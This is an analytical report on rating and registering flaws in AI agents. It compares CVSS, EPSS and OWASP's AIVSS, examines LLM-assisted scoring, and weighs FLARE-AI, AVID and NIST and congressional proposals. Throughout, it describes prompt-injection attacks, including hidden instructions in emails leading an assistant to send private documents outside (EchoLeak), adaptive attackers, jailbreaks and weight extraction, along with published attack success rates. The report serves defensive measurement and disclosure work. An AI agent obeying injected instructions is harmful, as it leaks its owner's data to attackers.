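These results are weaker evidence against CVSS than they appear. CVSS rates how bad a successful attack would be and how easy it is, while EPSS estimates how likely someone is to try. A CVSS score of 9 and an EPSS estimate of 2% can both be right for the same flaw, but the study would count them as disagreeing. The researchers also sorted most scores into ten equal bands, and EPSS gave nearly all of these flaws low values, so its bands could hardly have matched those of CVSS. Since Microsoft assigned all the CVSS scores, the study can't show how consistently different raters would score the same flaw.

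CVSS put more than half of the flaws in its top three bands, which is little help to a team that can fix only a few dozen a week. Still, it tended to give higher scores to flaws that attackers later exploited. EPSS was much more selective but missed most of the exploited flaws. Fewer than a fifth of them had reached an EPSS value of 50% before CISA listed them as exploited.

### Attacks that work only sometimes

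Flaws in AI agents are hard to rate partly because the same attack can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. CVSS has no rating for how often an attack works, and version 4.0's attack complexity metric explicitly excludes the number of attempts an attacker needs. An analyst could use the attack requirements metric, since one of FIRST's examples for it is an attack that may need several launches before it works. But that metric has only two values, so an injection that works half the time could get the same rating as one that almost never works.

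Version 3.1 is cruder. An analyst who thinks an attack is unreliable might rate its complexity as high, which for EchoLeak would lower Microsoft's score from 9.3 to 7.5 and NIST's from 7.5 to 5.9. Another analyst might keep the rating at low because the attacker can send more emails. The low rating is often better. If an injection works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of at least one success.

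CVSS scores reflect little of a supplier's progress in making an attack less likely to succeed. If retraining cuts a prompt injection's success rate from 50% to 1%, the base score may not change, because the attack is still possible and its consequences are the same. The temporal score in version 3.1 included a metric for how complete the available fix was, but FIRST dropped that metric in version 4.0, as INCIBE's *CVSS V4.0* notes. A success rate could fill this gap if people agree on how to measure it.

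### Harm that depends on the agent's tools

FIRST describes the base metrics as qualities that stay constant over time and across users' environments. That is roughly true of a memory error in a web browser. It is much less true of an agent, because the same weakness can be trivial or disastrous depending on what the owner has connected. The formula gives these scores for one prompt injection in one hypothetical agent, with the exploitability ratings that EchoLeak had and scope unchanged:

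| What the agent can do | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Read only published web pages | None | 0.0 |
| Read a few internal notes | Low confidentiality | 5.3 |
| Read the owner's whole mailbox | High confidentiality | 7.5 |
| Read and alter company files | High confidentiality and integrity | 9.1 |
| Run any command on the server | High for all three | 9.8 |

FIRST tells analysts to assume the reasonable worst case across deployments, and that the product is configured the way the attack needs. For a general-purpose agent framework, somebody has probably given it permission to run commands, so the worst case is close to the bottom row. Most prompt injections in such frameworks would then be critical, and the scores wouldn't help anyone decide which to fix first. If analysts consider only typical deployments, the score will be too low for the people at greatest risk. Two careful analysts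 could easily disagree about which worst case is reasonable.

CVSS users can correct for this by adjusting a score with environmental metrics, which describe their own systems, and FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends doing so. A company whose agent can read only public pages could reduce the impact ratings to none. For agents, this optional adjustment may determine most of the score. But NIST provides only base ratings, and a company can adjust them only if it knows which tools and data each of its agents can reach. Many companies presumably don't keep a list of these.

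### What counts as a loss

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Mansour Bahar and Wazan collected 56 attacks on language models from the research literature, eight of each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and data poisoning. They had three language models rate each attack using four systems, CVSS, SSVC, DREAD and OWASP Risk Rating, then averaged the ratings and checked the models' reasoning.

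They concluded that CVSS is poorly suited to such attacks because its ratings vary too little. The attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56, so it barely distinguished them, but that may only be because nearly everyone reaches language models over a network. The ratings also average three models' answers, which removes some variation. CVSS scores for the eight prompt-injection techniques ranged from 5.9 to 9.3, a wider spread than DREAD's 6.2 to 8.0. SSVC recommended immediate action for seven of the eight, so it distinguished between them even less.

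One of the eight techniques was indirect prompt injection, which EchoLeak also used. Mansour Bahar and Wazan's method gave it a score of 5.9, with high attack complexity, required user interaction, unchanged scope, a low loss of confidentiality and a high loss of integrity. Microsoft chose a different value for each of these five metrics when it scored EchoLeak. Part of the difference is legitimate, because EchoLeak was a specific flaw in a product full of private data, while the study rated a general technique whose severity depends on the product.

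The study also rated one jailbreak at 8.2, largely because it counted the model's forbidden answer as a high loss of integrity. Under the CVE Program's rules, a jailbreak that only changes what the attacker reads would probably have no security impact. An analyst who followed that reasoning would rate the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, giving a score of 0. The score therefore depends on whether the model's answer counts as data that the attacker has corrupted.

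The researchers recommend adding success rates, along with ratings for harms such as misinformation and lost trust. Success rates seem more urgent. CVSS measures security flaws, so a rating for misinformation would be useful only if the register also accepted failures unrelated to security.

CVSS already lets an industry add its own metrics while keeping the official ones. SecurityWeek reports that version 3.1 introduced a standard way to do this, after specialists in healthcare and industrial systems had long complained of misleading scores. Version 4.0 goes a little further by letting scorers count harm to human safety among an attack's effects beyond the vulnerable system. An extension for AI agents could record what tools an agent has and how often an attack works, without changing the base score that everyone else uses.

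### A separate score for agents

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, has proposed a scoring system for agents. The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) keeps the CVSS score and combines it with a second score for the risks that come from the product being an agent. In version 0.5, an analyst averages the two and then applies multipliers:

`AIVSS = (CVSS score + agentic risk score) ÷ 2 × multipliers`

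It is sensible to rate a flaw higher when it is in an agent, because a flaw in a program that acts on its own may well do more damage than the same flaw in one that waits for a person. But averaging the CVSS score with the agent's risk score can lower the rating instead. If a flaw has a CVSS score of 9.0 and the agent has a risk score of 5.0, the average is 7.0, which moves the flaw from critical to high. The result is lower than the CVSS score whenever the agent's risk score is, unless the multipliers make up the difference. Here they would have to come to about 1.29 to restore the 9.0.

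Most security teams look after browsers, servers and databases as well as agents, and they have one list of things to fix. On that list, a coding error scored at 9.0 in an ordinary program would rank above the same error in a moderately autonomous agent. The average would be enough for a team that looks after only agents, because it would compare AIVSS scores only with one another. Among flaws with the same CVSS score and the same multipliers, the one in the riskier agent gets the higher rating.

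Averaging the CVSS score with an agentic score also reduces disagreements between raters, but only because it gives the CVSS score less weight. With an agentic score of 5.0 and no multipliers, Microsoft's rating of EchoLeak would become 7.15 and NIST's would become 6.25. The gap would be half as wide, but whether scope changed would still be unsettled.

A formula could avoid lowering scores by adding a share of the gap between the CVSS score and 10. An agentic score of 5.0 would add half the gap, raising a 9.0 to 9.5. But in an agent with an agentic score of 9.0, a minor flaw with a CVSS score of 3.0 would rise to 9.3, which is far too high if the flaw reveals only the name of a log file. Averaging the two scores gives a more believable 6.0.

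A formula for scoring agent flaws can't be judged by arithmetic alone and needs to be tested against a set of those flaws that specialists have ranked by severity. The makers of CVSS likewise began with experts' opinions about real flaws and looked for an equation to match, and Mell and colleagues later checked the match. An agent score also needs a rule against counting the same danger twice. If the CVSS rating already assumes that the agent can run commands, adding points for its powerful tools would exaggerate the risk.

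### Scoring by language models

If people can't choose vectors consistently, a language model might do it at least as well and much faster. NIST told the Inspector General that it was exploring automated scoring. There is little evidence on its accuracy, and the results of the two available tests seem to conflict.

The Inspector General's staff tried an AI model and found it about as inconsistent as their specialists. They didn't name the model or give a figure, so this shows only that one model wasn't an obvious improvement.

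Mansour Bahar and Wazan got a much better result when they checked their method on nine known flaws that already had published ratings. The combined answers of the three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity) matched the published CVSS vector exactly for seven of the nine. Counting individual ratings, they matched on 66 of 68. (Two of the flaws used an older version of CVSS with six metrics.)

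This probably overstates how well the models would do on new flaws. The nine flaws had CVE IDs from 2014 to 2019, and their CVSS vectors had been public for years, so the models may have seen the answers in training. The models did much worse on SSVC, matching all four published values for only one of the nine flaws. The researchers attribute the few differences mainly to changes since the original assessments, such as attackers losing interest in a flaw. That could explain some of them, but the models would also do better on CVSS than on SSVC if they had memorised the CVSS vectors.

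For CVE-2019-9042, one wrong rating raised the score from 7.2 to 9.8. The published vector lists administrator-level privileges as required, but the models rated privileges as unnecessary. Llama also made a basic mistake with jailbreaks. It rated user interaction as required because the attacker had to type something, although the metric covers only people other than the attacker. Llama corrected the rating after the researchers explained this. A person who checks the reasoning can catch such errors, but checking takes up some of the time that automation was supposed to save.

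All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well be more accurate. A fair test would use flaws published after a model's training ended and have several trained analysts rate each flaw independently. Without several analysts, it is hard to say which ratings are correct. For example, Microsoft and NIST disagree on two of the eight ratings for EchoLeak.

If a CNA always used the same model, instructions and way of resolving doubtful cases, it would probably get similar vectors for similar flaws. Its scores would then be easier to compare, even if experts thought some were inaccurate. For flaws in agents, the instructions would have to settle questions that people now answer differently, such as whether a mailbox is outside an assistant's scope and which tools to assume the assistant has. Human raters could use those answers too.

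## How injection susceptibility and other behavioural failures could be recorded

A CVSS score doesn't include how often an attack works, which may be the most useful fact about a flaw in an AI agent. Anyone choosing between two agents would want to know which one attackers fool less often. Because this rate comes from an experiment, a record of it also has to describe the experiment.

### What a record would have to contain

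Suppose a tester sends hostile emails to an AI assistant to find out whether it will forward a private document to a stranger. A useful record might look like this:

| Field | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | A dated release of the model, not only its brand name |
| Surrounding software | Version 4.2 of the email assistant, with its injection filter on |
| Tools and permissions | Reads the whole mailbox and sends email without asking |
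| Class of attack | Instructions hidden in an incoming email |
| What counts as success | The document reaches an outside address |
| Attempts | 300 (30 different emails, 10 times each) |
| Result | 3 successes, or 1% (95% interval about 0.2% to 2.9%) |
| Date | 3 November 2026 |
| Who can mitigate it | The model's developer, the assistant's maker or the customer |

Most of these entries affect the result. The same model might do far worse without the filter, and the attack might always fail if the assistant had to ask its owner before sending anything. Testers should probably also state the language of the attacks, since Majumdar and colleagues point out that most tests of AI models use only English. To learn why one agent does better than another, a tester has to change one entry at a time. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes such a method, based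 on a study of 14 models.

The last row matters because a customer can often reduce the risk without a patch, for instance by removing the assistant's permission to send email.

### What the rates mean

An attack that succeeds 1% of the time still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, because the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

If all 300 attacks in a test fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. If the true rate is p, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the test rules out rates above that at the usual 95% confidence level. (Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same limit.) At a 1% success rate, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

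Ruling out lower rates takes many more attempts. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarises comments from companies and researchers to NIST, including Princeton's argument that critical infrastructure needs 99.9% to 99.999% reliability. If this means that attacks may succeed at most 0.1% to 0.001% of the time, a tester would need 3,000 to 300,000 attempts without a success.

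Small tests also give weak evidence that a fix worked. Suppose the assistant's maker updates it, repeats the test, and gets no successful attacks instead of three. Even if the update changed nothing, three successes across the two tests would all fall in the first about one time in eight. Recording the failure as fixed on this evidence would be premature.

These calculations treat the 300 attempts as independent, which they may not be. If each of the 30 emails either always works or never does, sending it ten times is no more informative than sending it once. The tester then has only 30 observations, and 30 failures are compatible with as many as 10% of such emails working. The record should therefore list the number of different attacks as well as the number of attempts.

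### Attackers who adapt

Real attackers also learn from failure. Suppose an attacker starts with a 1% chance of success and improves the email after each failure, raising the chance by one percentage point. After 20 attempts, the attacker has about a 90% chance of having succeeded, compared with 18% for 20 independent attempts at 1% each.

An attacker may be able to test attacks in private, because anyone can buy a subscription to a commercial assistant. They could try thousands of emails on their own account and send the victim only the one that works. The average success rate of attacks in a test is therefore a poor guide to the victim's risk from that email. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the Foundation for American Innovation and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told NIST of adaptive attacks that got past defences more than 90% of the time.

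A record should state whether the tester used a fixed list of attacks or adapted them, and how much effort the adaptation took. The attack success rate from a fixed list is useful for comparing two versions of the same product, but it is a poor estimate of what a determined attacker could do.

### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues propose, is the most fully worked-out attempt to collect reports of behavioural failures. It starts with three yes-or-no questions:

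1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the third question is yes, the form stops and directs the person to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The answers to the other two questions sort reports into four types: real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards. A prompt injection that nobody has yet used against a victim would presumably be a vulnerability, and an agent that might delete files by accident would presumably be a hazard. The form then shows only the questions relevant to the report's type.

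The comparison of existing systems shows why the team chose this design. Here are seven of the 12 systems, with FLARE-AI for comparison:

| System | Required fields | Total fields | Kinds of information | Shares reports with others | Has a route to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security form | 4 | 7 | 11 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's security form | 5 | 9–20 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| CERT Coordination Center | 13 | 23–29 | 13 | Yes | Yes |
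| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | 19 | Yes | No |
| AI Vulnerability Database | 6 | 13–19 | 11 | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | 9 | No | Yes |
| OECD framework | 7 | 29 | 21 | Yes | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | 22 | Yes | No |

(CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates repairs when several suppliers share a flaw. ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The OECD framework is not yet a public form, though some governments use it internally.)

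FLARE-AI covers the most kinds of information with few required questions. But the list the team used to compare forms doesn't include the number of attempts. The closest item is how widespread or frequent a problem is. FLARE-AI itself makes statistics from testing optional.

Longpre and colleagues include an example report in which a researcher extracts part of the weights of commercial language models by sending them carefully chosen queries. The report gives the flaw's prevalence as "uncommon", with no number. It lists the affected system as GPT-3.5-Turbo, without a dated version, but its description mentions only two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. A program that sorted reports by the system field would therefore file this one under a model missing from the description. The report is only an illustration, but real reporters are unlikely to be more careful.

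Once the form is complete, FLARE-AI produces a machine-readable file and suggests where to send it. If a report names a particular model, the suggestions include its developer and any relevant coordinators and databases. The person reporting makes the final choice, and FLARE-AI sends the report by email or directly to the recipient's system. It can also convert the report for other systems, for instance by supplying the attack vector, privileges and losses that a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) would want.

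FLARE-AI doesn't check whether a flaw is real, so each recipient has to. Someone could send a fabricated report to dozens of organisations at once, which could multiply the trouble that the fake SQLite records caused. Security researchers who tried the form worried that reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system, and suggested using software to recognise similar reports.

FLARE-AI also keeps no reports by default. This protects people who report flaws and gives attackers no central store to break into, but it means that FLARE-AI delivers reports and is not a register of them. A buyer who wants to know how often injections succeed against an agent would have to look elsewhere.

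There is little evidence that FLARE-AI works. Between June and August 2025, security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had already found, and the FLARE-AI team fixed problems that came up, such as confusing terms and a missing "unknown" option. The team has not yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or helps developers respond faster. Security researchers are also likely to find the form easier to use than most users would.

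An earlier experiment at the DEF CON 32 hacker conference tested how to verify reports. Participants received a description of what a model was supposed to do and submitted statistically valid reports of where it failed. An independent panel settled disputes. Longpre and colleagues cite this as proof that structured outside testing is feasible. It may be, but a public register would need a panel every week, without the fixed end date or ready supply of volunteers that a conference has.

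### Existing registers of AI failures

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) already gives AI failures public identifiers, much as CVE does for software flaws. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance runs AVID, and two of the three people who wrote *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* belong to the alliance. AVID's categories cover security, ethics and performance, so it can record failures that CVE would reject.

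Few people have used it. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) found only 40 vulnerabilities on its website, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023, and ten reports of specific cases, two of them from 2025. By comparison, CNAs published 40 CVE Records in under two hours on an average day in November 2026.

One of the 2025 reports describes a model that rates text as positive or negative. Its ratings of the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" were biased, changing with the country named. Nobody attacked the model and no data leaked, so this would not qualify for a CVE ID. But the report identifies a model that anyone can download, and anyone can repeat the test with a list of countries. This makes the failure easier to reproduce than many recorded prompt injections.

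The AI Incident Database has much more material, mostly from the news. By March 2026 it held 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, according to figures Krawczyk and colleagues cite. Most entries contain only basic facts such as the date, the system and who was harmed, because contributors rarely fill in the optional classifications.

Incident reports show that a failure can happen outside a laboratory and what damage it can do, which a test can't. But a buyer can't use an incident database to work out how often an agent fails, because nobody knows how many times people used the agent without an incident. A popular assistant may have more incidents than an obscure one simply because more people use it.

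### Test results that developers publish

Developers' own test results come closest to the record described above, because they include failure rates. When Anthropic announced a trial of Claude in the Chrome browser in August 2025, it said it had tested the agent on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Published rates can leave out information, however, and these are too old to show how current models perform.

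A rate of 23.6% matches 29 successes out of 123. No whole number of successes out of 123 gives 11.2%, so Anthropic probably counted a different number of attempts in the second test. Without that number, a reader can't calculate how uncertain the result is. On a smaller set of browser attacks, Anthropic reported a fall from 35.7% to zero. The 35.7% could be five successes in 14 attempts or ten in 28. If there were only 14 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 19% despite the result of zero.

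Even so, publishing such figures is much better than announcing that an agent is resistant to injection. The larger problem is that each developer chooses its own attacks, so the results of two companies are hard to compare. Google asked NIST for benchmarks designed for agents, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam. A common test would make results easier to compare, but developers could train their models to pass a fixed public test without making the agents much safer. Independent testers who keep writing new attacks could prevent this.

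### Proposals in Congress and at NIST

The U.S. House's *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024), introduced by Representative Deborah Ross and two colleagues, would have directed NIST to update the NVD to include vulnerabilities in AI systems. The draft before the House Science Committee would also have directed NIST to identify any characteristics of AI vulnerabilities that make the NVD unsuitable for managing them.

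A House committee approved the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act on 25 September 2024, five days after its introduction. The science policy news service FYI lists no later action, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Another 2024 House bill, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, would also have added AI vulnerabilities to the NVD, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex, but it never became law either.

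Ross tried again on 18 June 2026 with the U.S. House's *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026). The new bill would have NIST run a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws. It covers failures, accidents and misuse as well as vulnerabilities, even without malicious intent, according to Quiver Quantitative's *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. This is close to the broad definition Longpre and colleagues use. NIST could set up a national database or modify an existing one, according to PolicySoup's *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, so the bill leaves open whether to extend the NVD.

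The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0. This is weak evidence that it will pass, since the committee also approved the 2024 bill, which did not become law. The bill would give the job to NIST, which has already stopped trying to enrich every ordinary software flaw, so without more staff a new database could soon have a backlog too.

Senator Mark Warner introduced a more ambitious bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026). Companies, public bodies and researchers could voluntarily share confirmed or suspected incidents with NIST, which would group reports of the same incident under one identifier and distinguish security incidents from safety incidents. The bill would also require providers to enter the most capable models in a new registry before release. The registry could help with records of AI failures by giving each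 model an official name, much as NIST's dictionary gives software products their CPE names, but it would not cover the software around the model.

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), published in January before either of that year's bills appeared, asked about threats to agents, how to test agents and how updating them differs from patching other software. It did not mention CVE or the NVD. More than 80 organisations and individuals sent substantive comments by March. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network were among those who wanted a database for AI vulnerabilities similar to CVE. The most common request was for NIST to extend its existing guidance instead of creating something new. That guidance covers how organisations manage risk and secure their systems, so the request did not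 amount to support for adding behavioural failures to the CVE list.

So far the request has led to a summary, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), but not to a register. The commenters widely agreed that agents pose new security threats and that ordinary security practices need adapting to them. They also saw a role for government in helping people share information. Anthropic and Microsoft had complained that existing definitions of an incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) defines such incidents, but it does not treat prompt injection as their primary cause, because an agent under attack is following somebody's instructions.

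### Models that change without notice

Suppliers can replace the model behind a hosted agent without telling anyone. An earlier record may then describe a product that no longer exists, even though the name and web address are the same. Users often can't see which version they are using, and they may be unable to reproduce a failure after the supplier changes something.

Dating every result solves part of this problem, and so does repeating the test on a schedule, because a series of rates shows when the agent improved or got worse. If the person reporting can't see the version, the developer may be able to find it. FLARE-AI has an optional field for a conversation identifier, which the developer can use to look up what happened in its logs. This works only if the developer is willing to look and to share the answer.

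Customers can still use an old record of a failure to work out which period of their logs to search. An outdated pass is more dangerous. If the agent passed a test in March and its supplier changed the model in April, a customer may rely on protection that no longer exists. Registers could label every result as out of date after a few months or as soon as the supplier announces a new version.

The problem is much smaller for models that people download, since the tested file doesn't change.

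### What attackers could learn

A record that lets a developer reproduce an attack also lets an attacker reproduce it. In its request, NIST asked which disclosures might create new vulnerabilities. For prompt injection, the obvious answer is the text of a working attack. That text may also work on other companies' models, whose developers have not heard about it yet.

The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which a flaw is published only after it has been repaired. FLARE-AI adapts this by giving developers the full technical details and public databases less detail. A public record could give the class of attack, its success rate and the permissions that made it dangerous, but leave out the text of the attack.

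This works less well when no repair is complete. The text could remain dangerous for years, and outsiders could not check the result if the register kept it secret that long. A reasonable compromise would be to let a few independent testers hold the attacks and confirm the rates. These testers would attract thieves, as would any national database that stored the full reports.

Publishing only the rate still shows attackers which agents are easiest to fool. But attackers can find that out with little effort by testing the agents themselves, and most customers can't, so customers gain more from the rates than attackers do.

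### One weakness and many models

Prompt injection affects more than one company's products. *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, calls it "a currently unsolved weakness in large language models". If every susceptible model needed its own record, a register would soon fill with entries repeating the same fact. Recording every combination of fourteen models, five classes of attack and three sets of tools would take 210 entries, and new versions would soon make most of them obsolete.

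NVIDIA similarly objects to CVE IDs for models, arguing that an ID should not merely restate an attack that works on all of them. But buyers would learn something useful from a measurement of how often the attack works on each agent. It might work half of the time on one and 1% of the time on another, even though both have the weakness.

The register could avoid most of the repetition by keeping one record for each class of attack and attaching each agent's results to it. Five tables, each with a row for each of the 14 models, would then replace 210 separate records. Testing each row 300 times with each set of tools would take 63,000 attempts. This would require a lot of computing but perhaps not much human work, since software can run the attacks and often check whether they succeeded. People would still have to write new attacks as defences improved.

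FLARE-AI hasn't fully settled how to record a flaw that affects several models. Researchers who tried FLARE-AI were unsure whether to select every affected model individually, and suggested a way to show how common a flaw was across companies. Sending a report to several developers helps, but someone still has to recognise that their separate records concern the same weakness.

### Getting anyone to submit

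All these schemes are voluntary, and the developers with the worst results have the most reason not to publish them. If only the developers of resistant agents publish their rates, the public figures will make agents in general look safer than they are. A register may also receive few entries even when it is open to everyone, as with AVID, which has 40.

But voluntary standards can become hard to avoid. Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that a NIST standard is likely to become the benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and that government buyers and insurers will start to require it. A hospital could refuse to buy an agent without a recent test result. Such demands seem more promising than waiting for developers to disclose bad results voluntarily, though they would help customers with enough money to make them more than individuals.

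Outsiders can also submit results without the supplier's agreement, as long as they have access to the product and don't fear a lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues call for legal protection for researchers who act in good faith. Some laws require companies to report incidents, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems, but FLARE-AI does not format reports for regulators. A duty to report harm also wouldn't produce a success rate for an attack that nobody has used yet.

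### Extending CVE or linking to it

The CVE Program could add success rates to its own records. The format already lets organisations other than the CNA add data, which is how CISA attaches its SSVC ratings. Someone who looked up EchoLeak would then find the test results alongside the description and score. This would require no new identifiers, and more than 500 CNAs already know how to publish records.

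But adding a success rate to a CVE Record helps only if the record exists. Most jailbreaks don't qualify for one, and OpenAI generally doesn't assign IDs to flaws on its own servers, so many of the most widely used agents would have few or no records to attach a rate to. A success rate also applies to one configuration on one date, whereas a CVE Record describes a flaw across a range of versions. Repeated tests would require constant changes to records that NIST no longer routinely rechecks. A CNA that can barely keep up with false bug reports also lacks the capacity to run 300 attacks to check a percentage.

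A separate register could accept failures that CVE rejects, keep every result as agents change, and group the results by class of attack. It would need its own staff, money and list of agents, so it might end up as empty as AVID or as dependent on one sponsor as CVE. It could also split information about a single flaw between two places. An administrator who found only the CVE Record for an email assistant might believe the latest version was safe, even though the separate register recorded that a reworded attack still worked 5% of the time.

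Links between CVE Records and the separate register would reduce that risk with little extra work. A CVE Record already contains a list of references, so a CNA could add a link to the test results without changing anything else. The register could list any CVE ID for a product next to each of its results. If the maker of an email assistant blocked one route for stealing documents, the CVE Record would give the corrected version, and the linked tests would show how often attackers could still get the documents some other way. A failure without a CVE ID could appear only in the register.

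The separate register seems the better place for the measurements, if somebody pays for regular tests instead of relying only on submissions. It could start with a few widely used agents and two or three classes of attack, which would show fairly quickly whether buyers and developers used the results. Until then, CNAs could add published test results to the references of the prompt-injection records they already maintain.
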